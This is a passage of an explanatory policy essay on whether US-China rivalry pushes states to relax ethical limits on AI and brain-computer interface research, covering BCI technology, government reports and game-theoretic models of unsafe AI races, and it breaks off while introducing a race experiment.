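# Does Rivalry Between States Push Them Toward Unethical AI and Brain Research?

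## What the claim says and the background it needs

A common argument in technology policy holds that governments with fewer ethical limits on research will pull ahead of those with more, and that the more cautious governments must relax their limits or lose. People make this argument about artificial intelligence (AI) and, increasingly, about neurotechnology, meaning devices and methods that measure, interpret or alter nervous system activity. They usually have in mind a rivalry between the United States and China, with Europe as a cautious bystander.

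The American commentator Scott Jennings gave a typical version of the claim about AI in September 2026. According to Townhall's *Scott Jennings Calls the AI Panic Will Give China the Advantage* (2026), he wrote that he did not object to responsible guardrails, but that "handicapping American innovation while China speeds ahead with zero regulation" was foolish. Max Hodak, a former president of Elon Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink, has made a similar argument about medicine. In Semafor's *A Sputnik moment*, he warned that the best cancer care might be available only in Shanghai within ten years unless the United States undertook "significant regulatory reform". Hodak now runs another neurotechnology firm, so he has a stake in faster approvals. *China’s swift moves on brain-computer interfaces challenge Europe and the US* (2026), a comment from MERICS, a German institute that studies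 China, argues that Europe's "risk-averse and ethics-heavy approach" may harm its ability to compete.

### Three statements in one

Jennings's sentence runs together three statements that need separate evidence:

1. A rival state is less constrained.
2. Being less constrained gives it a lead.
3. This makes other states loosen their own constraints.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. A lax country can still be behind if it lets surgeons put electrodes into patients who barely understand the risks but its factories cannot make an electrode that lasts. If two countries both require long animal studies before the first human operation, neither gains an advantage from skipping them, even though doing so might save a year. Loosening requires only a belief, so a government that wrongly thinks its rival has dropped safety testing may drop its own.

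A government that sees a lax rival take the lead can also keep its own ethical rules and spend more money, train more engineers or accept second place. Policy papers often combine these responses with deregulation. For example, *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a staff paper from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which the US Congress set up, recommends a national coordination office and a large research programme, neither of which changes ethical rules. It also recommends faster approval of clinical trials, which might change them.

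A "lead" can mean the first product on sale, the most patients treated, the best-performing device or a working military system, and a country can be ahead on one of these and behind on another. China's approval of a brain implant for commercial use in March 2026, for instance, was a lead in the first sense. "Loosen" has to cover shelving a planned rule for fear of a rival as well as repealing an existing one, since the government gives way in both cases. Predicting that states will loosen their rules is also different from recommending that they do. Jennings was recommending it, whereas many of the people who warn about races are predicting it and dislike what they predict.

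### How a brain-computer interface works

Most of the argument about neurotechnology concerns the brain-computer interface (BCI), a system that turns brain signals into commands for a machine, sends signals into the brain, or does both. *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), a technology assessment by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), divides the path from brain to machine into three steps: the system measures brain signals, decodes what the user intends, and controls a device.

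A spinal injury can cut the connection between a person's brain and hand. When they imagine closing their fingers, cells in their motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement, still fire. Electrodes pick up the resulting tiny voltage changes. Electronics amplify them and filter out interference, including some from the muscles and eyes. Software then reduces the recording to a few features, such as how often a particular neuron fires or how strong the signal is in a given frequency band.

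The decoder is the program that turns those features into a command. The simplest kind multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The total sets, for example, how fast a cursor moves to the left. The weights come from a calibration session, in which the user imagines movements on instruction while the software looks for the weights that best match the recordings to the instructions. Every user needs a calibration because everyone's signals differ. After that, the user watches the cursor and adjusts. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts this feedback as a separate stage.

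Other systems also send signals into the brain. Xu and colleagues describe stimulators for Parkinson's disease that detect an abnormal rhythm in the patient's brain and adjust the electrical stimulation in response.

### Worn, surface and penetrating devices

BCIs differ most in where the sensors sit. Wearable BCIs are caps or headbands. Surgeons place implantable BCIs on the surface of the brain, on the membrane around it, or in the tissue itself. GAO also counts a device as implantable if doctors thread it through a vein in the neck into a blood vessel in the brain. The comparison below draws on Xu and colleagues.

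| Type | Where the sensors sit | Finest detail | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn cap (electroencephalography, EEG) | Scalp | Centimetres | Weak signal; interference from muscles and eyes |
| Blood-vessel implant | Inside a vessel in the brain | Millimetres | Long-term blood thinners; irreversible placement |
| Surface grid | On the brain or its outer membrane | Millimetres | A hole in the skull; little long-term data |
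| Penetrating array | Inside the brain tissue | 10 to 100 micrometres | Open-skull surgery; infection risk; signal fades over time |

Only the penetrating array can pick out single neurons. Its drawbacks are the surgery and the upkeep. According to *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface*, systems that rely on the firing of individual neurons typically need frequent recalibration because the signal drifts.

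A device that records finer detail does not necessarily work better. Engineers often compare BCIs in bits per second, which measures how much information a system can read from the brain and turn into commands each second. CzechCrunch's *Stačí pomyslet a počítač poslechne* lists Neuralink, which threads electrodes into the tissue, at more than 10, and the Chinese firm NeuroXess, which lays a mesh on the surface, at 5.2. But *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a review of published trials, found that in 2023 a surface system communicated faster than penetrating ones for the first time. Even those results are hard to compare, because the penetrating system was choosing from a much larger vocabulary.

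Devices that record better signals generally put the patient at greater risk, which matters for the argument about ethics. A sleep headband can go on sale with few formalities. A penetrating array needs a volunteer who will let a surgeon open their skull, and most of the rules that people accuse rivals of ignoring exist to protect such volunteers.

### Where AI enters

Machine-learning decoders in a BCI find patterns in brain signals that a hand-tuned formula would miss. GAO reports that AI can also shorten calibration, which is otherwise very slow. Language models help people who cannot speak by predicting the words they are trying to produce, much as a phone completes a text message.

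The other link runs from the brain to AI. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology lists training the next generation of AI models on brain data among the potential uses of BCIs. This could mean building better decoders or improving general-purpose AI. Larger collections of recordings would clearly help with decoders, and much of the paper's discussion of data concerns that. Whether they would also improve general-purpose AI is more speculative, and the paper doesn't explain how they would. If they would not, a medical privacy rule would at most put a country at a disadvantage in building BCIs, rather than in the wider AI race.

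### Civilian and military uses

BCIs are still used mainly in medicine. They have let people with paralysis move robotic arms and people without speech communicate through a computer, and they can support rehabilitation after a stroke. Hindustan Times reported in 2026 that around 20 companies in China sell worn devices to consumers for purposes that include sleep and gaming. Chinese plans also include monitoring drivers' attention and miners' safety, according to CzechCrunch. Some of the underlying research is not aimed at treating patients. *Bibliometric Analysis of China’s Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found an emphasis on detecting cognitive and emotional states.

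*Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (Mantellassi and Madziwa, 2025), a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, contains the fullest list of military uses. Mantellassi and Madziwa consider steering drones and other uncrewed vehicles by neural command one of the most likely. Armies might also use brain imaging to notice when a soldier's concentration is failing or to assign recruits to suitable roles, and interrogators might want it for lie detection. The list also includes treatment, since neurotechnology may help soldiers who have lost limbs or have post-traumatic stress. They consider the idea that commanders could alter a soldier's behaviour through an implant speculative, and they describe the whole military field as being at a very early stage.

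Research of this sort is dual-use, meaning it serves both civilian and military or security purposes. A decoder that lets someone move a wheelchair by imagining movement could, with further work, steer a drone. Much of AI is also dual-use. For example, programs that find tumours in scans are similar to programs that find vehicles in satellite pictures. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the technique alone what a laboratory intends. Military funding does not prove a military aim either, because armies also pay for prosthetics.

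### What counts as a constraint

Here, a constraint is any rule or practice that limits research for ethical reasons. The constraints on AI research differ a lot from those on brain research.

In brain research, constraints mostly protect the people and animals under study. The main one is ethics review, in which a committee checks a study's risks, its benefits and the consent of its subjects before approving it. China's 2024 guidelines for brain-computer interface (BCI) research, in CSET's translation, permit trials of innovative devices for life-threatening rare diseases that have no other effective treatment, but only with full informed consent and under the national rules on medical devices and clinical research. China Daily's *Risks and benefits of BCI call for clear eye* (2026) describes the risks such rules guard against: surgery can go wrong, a device may capture or interpret more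 brain activity than intended, and nobody yet knows how years of continuous use affect the brain.

Participants still need some protection after a trial ends. Experts told GAO that some participants had their implants removed because no money or medical support was available afterwards. The recordings also remain, and Axios' *Brain implants fuel U.S.-China bioscience rivalry* (2026) raises the question of whether America's main health-privacy law covers them. In an army, consent becomes doubtful. Mantellassi and Madziwa ask whether a soldier could really refuse an enhancement.

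AI research mostly puts people outside the laboratory at risk, and a company cannot ask everyone its model might harm for consent, the way a surgeon can ask a patient. So the constraints concern safety tests, the use of personal data, surveillance, and weapons that act with little human control. Some are voluntary. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. It relies largely on measures such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

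A country's ethical record in either AI or brain research is a poor guide to its record in the other. A government might protect surgical patients carefully while using AI to watch its whole population.

Many rules slow developers down without being ethical constraints. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that Chinese regulators make companies censor chatbots so that the answers echo the Communist Party's positions. This burdens Chinese firms but does not make them more ethical. In the United States, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology complains that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, does not pay for implantable BCIs. The lack of coverage discourages investors and protects no one. The Commission's staff also propose that one central committee should review a trial that runs at several hospitals. This proposal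 is harder to classify because it would save time but would also loosen an ethical constraint if the central committee were less careful than the local ones.

### Four levels of laxity

"Less constrained" is vague in another way, because a state can be lax at four different levels.

Law is the most visible of these. The staff paper states that China has no privacy or security regulations specific to neural data (recordings of brain or nerve activity and what people infer from them), but that covers only one narrow kind of law. Tech Policy Press' *China’s first commercial brain implant shows why neurotechnology needs governance* describes the field as governed by a patchwork of medical-device law, privacy law, cybersecurity requirements and research ethics, so the lack of a statute on neural data may leave a large or small gap in protection. UNESCO's 2025 Recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology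 is not binding, but international texts like it can influence national law.

Ethics review is the layer below the law. Two countries may have identical statutes, yet a committee in one sends back half the proposals it sees while a committee in the other approves everything its hospital submits. Enforcement is separate from both. If inspectors never come and nobody loses a licence for ignoring the committee, strict rules may change very little.

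Last, there is secret practice, meaning military or intelligence work that outsiders cannot see. A state could run careful public hospitals and a reckless classified laboratory at the same time, and its statutes and trial registries would reveal little about the laboratory. But secrecy is not evidence of abuse, since governments classify plenty of research that harms nobody.

People arguing about rival states often confuse these levels. They conclude from a missing law that clinics operate without limits, or from a strict guideline that researchers obey it. Either conclusion needs evidence of what clinics and researchers actually do.

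### The three positions

The advantage argument is that governments with fewer constraints gain a lead over those with more. The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) reports President Trump using this argument when he says that robust AI regulation would let China seize the advantage. The race-pressure argument is that competition leads all sides to lower their standards, whatever each would prefer. Mantellassi and Madziwa see this danger in military neurotechnology. The overstatement argument is that the race, or the benefit of lax standards, is exaggerated and often invoked to avoid regulation. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* makes this argument about AI.

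The disagreements between these positions are less clear-cut than their names suggest. The advantage argument holds only if a rival has lax standards and really gains from them. The race-pressure argument depends on neither condition, because two equally careful states that distrust each other could still push each other to lower their standards. And someone who thinks the race is largely imaginary can still worry that belief in it will lower standards.

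## The case that less constrained governments gain an advantage

The strongest version of the argument is that looser rules let engineers learn faster. A company improves a brain implant by testing it in people, seeing what fails and building the next version. Each round needs a regulator's permission, volunteers, money and data. If companies in one country finish a round in two years and their foreign rivals take four, they get twice as many attempts, and the recordings from their extra patients help them train better decoders. A modest difference in rules could then produce a large gap in technology. Senator Todd Young, who chairs the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, told Axios that "China is moving strategic technologies like BCI faster than the United States can."

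### Where the speed could come from

Approval times are the easiest part to measure. Ebani Dhawan writes in Tech Policy Press that China's medical-device regulator runs a special review for innovative devices. Applicants must hold a Chinese patent on the device's core mechanism and show that its main working principle is new to China. Devices that qualify get priority in testing and evaluation, and in 2024 they were approved in an average of 180 days, about half the standard time. Dhawan says the equivalent route at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes just over 300 days at best.

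Before a brain-computer interface can be approved, it must be tested in volunteers who are severely disabled but well enough for brain surgery, and such people are hard to find. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's staff write that Australia and China attract developers because they recruit patients faster and have a route for trials started by investigators rather than companies. Few people accuse Australia of neglecting patients, which suggests that speed doesn't require lax ethics. American trials are advancing too. According to The News International's *Who will lead the Brain-Computer Interface race?* (2026), the FDA has let Neuralink start a pivotal trial, the kind that supports an application for approval.

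Freer access to data may also speed development, since a company that can pool its patients' recordings freely should build better decoders. The Commission's staff count China's lack of rules specific to neural data as an advantage, and GAO has acknowledged that giving patients more control over their data could limit developers' ability to improve their algorithms. The Trump administration complained more broadly, in the U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), that adversaries had "raced ahead of us in amassing vast troves of scientific data". Public attitudes may matter as much as law. Kosal and Putney (2022), in *Neurotechnology and international security*, cite a survey in which Americans were less likely than Chinese respondents to approve of technologies that collect data on individuals, and strongly disliked government use of such data.

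A government can also create a market by agreeing to pay. Dhawan reports that China's health-insurance agency built its pricing system for BCIs about a year before there was a product to price. When the regulator approved a hand-movement implant from the Shanghai firm Neuracle in March 2026, the agency gave it a billing code within 48 hours. Officials in Anhui province have also set a target of approving three clinical trials of implanted electrodes by 2028, according to Hindustan Times. Unlike the billing code, this target might raise an ethical problem if it makes reviewers reluctant to refuse weak proposals.

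The military version of the argument is that civilian results reach the armed forces sooner in China. Kosal and Putney write that China blurs the line between its civilian and military sectors, which could eventually let the army acquire dual-use technology faster. They also find that Chinese military strategists and the scientists running the China Brain Project, the national neuroscience programme, both want to combine human and machine intelligence. The American counterpart, the BRAIN Initiative, works with military research agencies but limits its stated goals to understanding the brain and treating its disorders. Kosal and Putney describe how a device could pass from civilian to military use, but they do not identify an implant that has gone from a Chinese hospital to the Chinese army.

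Some countries also allow experiments that others would refuse. The best-documented involve monkeys, which researchers use to test implants before trying them in people. Kosal and Putney report that the European Union used only 6,000 monkeys in research in 2011, because of strict limits that reflect public values. China has tried to attract European and American primate researchers with equipped laboratories, good salaries and ample funding. This is probably the clearest case of a country benefiting from another's moral objections. It fits the United States less well. American laboratories used 75,000 monkeys in 2017, so their problem was supply. Between 60% and 80% of the animals came from China, which stopped exporting them in 2020 because of the pandemic.

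Claims that a government has run experiments on people that other governments refuse to do are far more serious than claims about primate research. In 2020, John Ratcliffe, then US Director of National Intelligence, alleged that China had tested soldiers in the hope of enhancing them biologically. Checking a claim about secret work requires a different kind of evidence from counting research monkeys.

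Only some of these mechanisms depend on lax ethical standards. Pooling recordings without consent does, and so does running an experiment that an ethics committee elsewhere would reject. But a well-staffed regulator or an insurer that plans ahead can save months even under strict rules. Evidence that China moves faster for all the reasons above would therefore not show that lax ethical standards make it faster.

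### The Commission staff's paper

Staff at the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology published a detailed American version of the argument in September 2026, after an April meeting with experts from industry, venture capital, universities and government. They note at the end that its content and recommendations do not necessarily represent the Commission's official positions, but Axios reported it as the Commission's own analysis.

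The staff argue that the United States has long led BCI research and that China is now overtaking it with a coordinated strategy. In July 2025 the Chinese government named BCIs a "future industry", alongside quantum technology and 6G, and set goals for 2030. The staff treat the March 2026 approval as a sign that the strategy works, since China took a device from first human trials to approval and reimbursement while the United States still had no implantable BCI on sale. They expect the leading country to gain in health, the economy and defence, and they mention soldiers steering drone swarms by thought.

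Most of the domestic obstacles the staff list have little to do with ethics. At least six federal bodies fund or regulate BCIs without shared milestones. The BRAIN Initiative's funding has dropped by about half in three years, and its legal authorisation expires in 2027. Many implants fail after the first year because the signal degrades or the battery gives out, and only select hospitals can perform the surgery. Researchers train decoders on small datasets that they do not share. Monkeys are scarce, and the government is trying to move away from animal testing. However, the staff also blame the FDA, whose process they think is too slow for devices that change this quickly. They cite a 5.9% chance of approval and an average wait of 11.1 years for new neurological treatments, though both figures come from a report on drug development.

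The staff's proposed remedies follow the same pattern. Besides the coordination office and the research programme, they want a "Web of Biological Data" where researchers could access neural and clinical records in one place. They want the FDA to publish the most common faults in BCI applications and to tell each company what was missing and why it matters. They also want the RAPID programme, announced in April 2026, to include BCIs. RAPID brings Medicare's experts into the FDA's review early, which might cut the wait between approval and national coverage from about a year to two months. None of these proposals obviously makes patients less safe, although the shared database's effect on privacy would depend on terms that the staff do not set out.

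Two proposals do affect the protection of volunteers. One is a single central ethics review for trials at several hospitals. The other is a "risk-based approach" to clinical holds, which are FDA orders that stop a trial from starting or continuing until the company resolves a problem. Weighing the risk first would save time without endangering volunteers if the FDA now holds up trials over minor gaps in the paperwork. But if it holds them up over real doubts about a device, fewer holds would mean more people receiving doubtful implants. The staff say they want these changes to close the gap in trial start times with countries such as China, so the rivalry is a direct reason for proposing to change a safety rule. In the same passage they call for "maintaining the FDA's standards for safety and effectiveness".

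### Kosal and Putney's prediction

Margaret Kosal and Joy Putney, both at the Georgia Institute of Technology, asked which of the two countries would adopt BCIs first for commercial and military use. They could not fit a statistical model because no country had widely adopted BCIs, so they compared the two on factors that might plausibly drive adoption.

| Factor | United States | China | Favours |
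|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation system | Strong basic research and private investment | Mostly public funding; strength in cheap manufacturing | United States |
| Brain-project budget | $6 billion over its lifetime | About $1 billion expected | United States |
| Market share, 2019 | North America had about 40% of world revenue | No separate figure | United States |
| BCI patents since 2010 | About 5,000 more | Similar total | Nearly even |
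| Government structure | Power changes hands at elections | Stable aims; power to mandate adoption | China |
| Project and military goals | Project goals are medical and scientific | Project and army share an interest in brain-machine intelligence | China |
| Social norms | Individualist; wary of data collection | Collectivist; longer-term outlook | China |
| Research monkeys | Around 40,000 in colonies | Nearly 300,000 | China |

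Kosal and Putney turned this into two hypotheses. The United States will adopt BCIs first if research capacity, funding and market share matter most, and China will if government structure, shared goals, social norms and access to research monkeys matter most. To choose between them, they looked at who was already using BCIs, assuming that early use tends to grow. State-owned Chinese power and railway companies had reported putting EEG headsets on workers to monitor their attention or alertness. Companies operating in the United States advertised headsets for the same purpose, but Kosal and Putney knew of no employer there that used them. They concluded that China would probably adopt first in both sectors.

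That is thin evidence for choosing between two hypotheses. It consists largely of media reports about headsets that, as Kosal and Putney concede, may not work very well. It also cannot show which of the four factors on China's side had an effect. Monkey research certainly did not, because a headset that only reads signals from the scalp can be developed without it. The scores for social norms come from a framework built on surveys of IBM employees and other groups, and the link from those scores to new technology comes from studies of mobile phones and data analytics. Kosal and Putney also acknowledge that they had much less information about China than about the United States, that official data from authoritarian states is often unreliable, and that better information might change their conclusion.

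The framework is still useful because it separates inventing a technology from adopting it. Kosal and Putney put the United States ahead in research and expect China to lead in adoption. The two Chinese advantages that most resemble weak constraints, the power to mandate use and the public's tolerance of data collection, both help with adoption. A railway that orders its drivers to wear headsets will have a high adoption rate whether or not the headsets detect fatigue. China's approval of Neuracle's implant in 2026 fits the prediction about commercial adoption, but a device for people with spinal injuries is very weak evidence about military adoption.

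### Europe's caution and Hodak's warning

The MERICS comment applies the argument to Europe, which is supposedly held back by too much concern for ethics. Altynay Junusova, the MERICS analyst it quotes, accepts that putting safety first reduces risk but thinks it may also slow the path from laboratory to clinic and then to market. The comment contrasts this with the scale of Chinese support, citing a brain-science fund of 11.6 billion yuan (about €1.5 billion) launched in December 2025, 4 billion yuan of investment in BCI firms in the first quarter of 2026, and BCI units in more than 30 hospitals.

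Those figures describe money and organisation. The comment does not name a European device that ethics rules have delayed. Junusova wants Europe to invest more and match China's policy support, but she does not ask it to relax its safety rules. She also concedes that devices like Neuracle's are still some way from commercial viability.

At a Semafor conference in San Francisco in 2026, Max Hodak went further in his warning about American medicine and called for regulatory reform. But he attributed China's progress to "executing very competently" and understanding what BCIs could do, and nothing in his reported remarks suggests that he thinks China is winning by mistreating patients. He has a considerable stake in faster approvals, since his company, Science Corp., had raised $230 million in March to bring a retinal implant to market.

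### The American argument about AI

American officials make the same argument about AI, but they think the United States is ahead. In a February 2025 speech, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, US Vice President Vance (2025) credited the American lead to "an open regulatory environment" that had encouraged experiment and investment. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

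Vance used Europe as his cautionary example. He complained about the cost of complying with the EU's data-protection law, and said that some smaller firms had blocked European users to avoid it. He portrayed authoritarian governments mainly as stealing AI technology and using it for surveillance and propaganda. If Vance is right, light regulation helps a country lead, but it has helped the United States, which fits poorly with the popular claim that China is the one gaining from a lack of rules.

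Vance did not show that light regulation caused America's lead, or try to separate its effects from those of other factors. In the same speech, he listed America's advantages in chip design and algorithms and predicted that over half of the world's AI spending in 2028 would take place there. Any of these could explain much of the lead.

The U.S. federal government turned the argument into policy in its Action Plan of July 2025. The introduction describes a "race to achieve global dominance in AI", according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The plan calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It instructs agencies to find and revise or repeal rules that hinder AI, to consider a U.S. state's AI regulations when awarding AI-related funding, and to review past consumer-protection cases that might burden developers.

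### What people conclude from the argument

Someone who accepts all of this could conclude that a country should lower its ethical standards to match its rival's, keep its standards but remove delays that protect nobody, or try to lead so that its own norms spread instead of its rival's. When officials talk about a race, critics usually think they mean the first, but most of the official texts argue for the other two.

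The AI texts come closest to arguing for lower standards. Vance said that the future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", and the Action Plan praises President Trump for rescinding his predecessor's executive order on AI. But Vance also said he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said in a statement quoted by News From The States that the country must "avoid Orwellian uses of AI".

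The plan backs these assurances with some specific measures. It allows states to pass "prudent laws", promises privacy protections for scientific datasets, and funds research into how AI models work and how to test them. It also adds a new requirement that institutions with federal research funding buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that screen orders and check customers. The government would enforce this rather than rely on voluntary promises. The administration seems to want fewer rules overall but stricter ones where it sees a security threat.

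On brain research, the Commission's staff argue mainly for reducing delays. Whether that lowers standards depends on the purpose of each delay, which can be hard for outsiders to judge. With the proposal on clinical holds, for example, they can learn little from a promise to maintain standards until the FDA decides which holds to drop.

The staff also link leadership in BCI to setting norms, warning that letting adversaries drive innovation "risks ceding the technical and ethical leadership" of the field. Kosal and Putney lend this warning some support, noting that existing weapons treaties do not cover neurotechnology, so whoever uses it first may shape what others come to accept. MERICS reports that China is promoting its own BCI vocabulary, data formats and system designs in international standards bodies, and The News International reported in November 2026 that the Chinese industry ministry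 planned another working group on BCI standards. In AI, the Action Plan calls for American diplomats to counter authoritarian influence in the same kinds of organisation.

But a country could write the standard for data formats without having any say over whether a soldier may refuse an implant. Leading for the sake of norms also requires speed. Someone who wants their country to lead so that it can protect patients can end up backing the same shortcuts as someone who only wants to win, and a country that took enough of those shortcuts would have weaker norms to spread once it led.

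## The case that competition lowers everyone's standards

According to the race-pressure argument, fear of losing can push a government into such shortcuts even if its rival's standards are no lower than its own. The argument holds only if there is a prize for coming first, the competitors are somewhat hostile to each other, and they believe that taking less care will make them faster.

Researchers have examined this logic with game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. They look for an equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Even sensible, well-meaning players can end up in a reckless equilibrium. Most of these models are about AI, and most assume that a disaster would hurt every competitor. In brain research, the people at risk are usually patients and volunteers, so the results need checking before anyone applies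 them to that field.

### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number for how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If it doesn't, there is a disaster.

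A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, one leads by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5, meaning each team values a rival's safe win half as much as its own. If the leader chooses a safety level (the chance of avoiding disaster) of 0.6, the laggard can win by choosing slightly less than 0.4. Winning is then worth almost 0.4 to the laggard and losing is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3, so it chooses the lower safety level. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to 0.4. The laggard would then have to go below 0.2 to win, which would be worth slightly less than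 0.2, while losing would be worth half of 0.4, or 0.2. The laggard therefore has no reason to undercut the leader, which wins with a 60% chance of disaster.

In general, the leader's safety in equilibrium is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This gives the following chances of disaster:

| Lead | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
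| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

Doubling the lead helps as much as halving the enmity. When the teams are tied, even slight enmity leads them to drop every precaution. Dropping precautions leaves both teams worse off. In the worked example, the leader expects 0.4 and the laggard 0.2, but they would get 1 and 0.5 if both took full precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also studied teams whose capabilities vary at random. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is at its maximum, their formulas put the chance of disaster at 50% for two teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. With five such teams, it is 80%. For two teams that know both capabilities, it is 67%, so this knowledge makes the two-team race more dangerous.

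The danger also depends on how much speed a team gains by skimping on precautions. If capabilities range from 0 to 2 instead, precautions matter less to the outcome, and two uninformed teams take no risks. The race-pressure argument therefore has the same weak point as the advantage argument, since both depend on how much a country gains by dropping ethical rules. If most delays in brain research come from scarce funding and slow insurers, as much of the American evidence suggests, the gain would be small and a well-informed government would feel little pressure to drop the rules, though a badly informed one might do so anyway.

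Enmity depends partly on how the winner shares the prize. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added a promise by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits. If the winner gives half to causes that the firms value as much as their own profits, the effective enmity halves. In the worked example, the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%. The promise would probably work less well between states, whose enmity includes fear of attack as well as fear of lost income.

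### When the laggard or the leader takes more risk

The teams in Armstrong's model choose once, but a state can wait until it understands a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) includes this option in a model of two states racing for a decisive military or political advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, with some chance of moving up in each period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it safely, which gives states a reason to wait.

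The laggard's behaviour depends on how much it minds losing and how well its cruder technology works. If it minds only moderately, or its technology has little chance of winning, it waits until it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous than one with a wide lead. But a hostile laggard will gamble on crude technology that has some chance of winning. If this laggard catches up, it becomes more careful, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. A narrower lead can therefore make the race safer here, whereas in Armstrong's model it always makes the known race more dangerous.

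The leader reacts to what it expects from the laggard. If the laggard is about to deploy something reckless, the leader may rush out its own risky version to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster that hurts them both. If the leader expects the laggard to act carefully after catching up, it can wait.

Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20% there is an equilibrium in which the laggard holds back, and above 20% there is one in which the leader also waits. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore bring both states back into the race, though making the technology much safer than that would still help.

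Applying this to the United States and China requires knowing which country is behind. In brain implants, each government could think it is behind, the United States in getting products to market and China in research.

### When the fear of disaster is enough

Shared danger also gives competitors a reason to hold back. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when this reason is strong enough to make two profit-seeking firms slow down without a government's help. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time, while safety research advances steadily but more slowly than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the leading firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes further, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment, and the risk may grow as the firm gets further ahead of safety research.

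The firms can race, which means always going at top speed, or pace themselves by keeping level with safety research. Faster progress raises a firm's profits, but its rival's progress lowers them. Take one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, in which a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the top speed. If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains 2 − 1 = 1 for every extra unit of progress, and they make half a unit more progress in each period. The gain is 0.5 per period. If only one firm speeds up, it gains twice as much, or 1 per period. These two numbers divide the possible disaster rates into three ranges:

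- **Below 0.5,** racing forever pays better than pacing forever, even if the rival races too. The firms cannot keep up permanent restraint. If they also care little enough about the distant future, permanent racing is the only possible outcome when they start level with safety research.
- **Between 0.5 and 1,** both firms would earn more by pacing together, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. Either outcome can last.
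- **Above 1,** slowing down pays even against a rival that never does, so racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

In the middle range, a leader earns almost as much by showing restraint as by racing. With a disaster rate of 0.9 and a rival that always races, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profits if it slows down for a while, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. The difference is under 2%, but it is enough to make the leader race.

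An important exception is the most dangerous range, where the firms are already far beyond what safety research can handle. The leader may still race there, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. Fudenberg and Koh's result is therefore more relevant to starting a dangerous race than to stopping one that is well under way.

Secrecy makes restraint harder in the middle range. If a firm can develop a model internally before its rival sees it, it can race during that time and build a lasting lead before the rival responds. A longer delay before the rival sees the model allows a bigger lead, and beyond a certain delay the firms can no longer keep pacing. Transparency makes no difference in the lowest range, where the firms would rather race, and restraint can survive any delay in the highest range.

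This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model make a single choice and cannot respond to each other, so from information they learn only how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can punish a rival that speeds up, provided they find out in time. A government could reasonably want to know whether its rival is keeping a promise but be better off not knowing exactly how close the rival is to winning.

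*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), adds the problem of trust. In its model, each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a delay, and suspects that the rival may be the kind that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Stopping first makes sense again only when detection becomes even faster.

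Both papers are about firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think that their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

### People playing the race

The models show what players would do if they calculated well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave. Of the 471 participants recruited online, 340 finished. Participants played in pairs as rival technology companies and chose between "safe" and "unsafe" development in each round.

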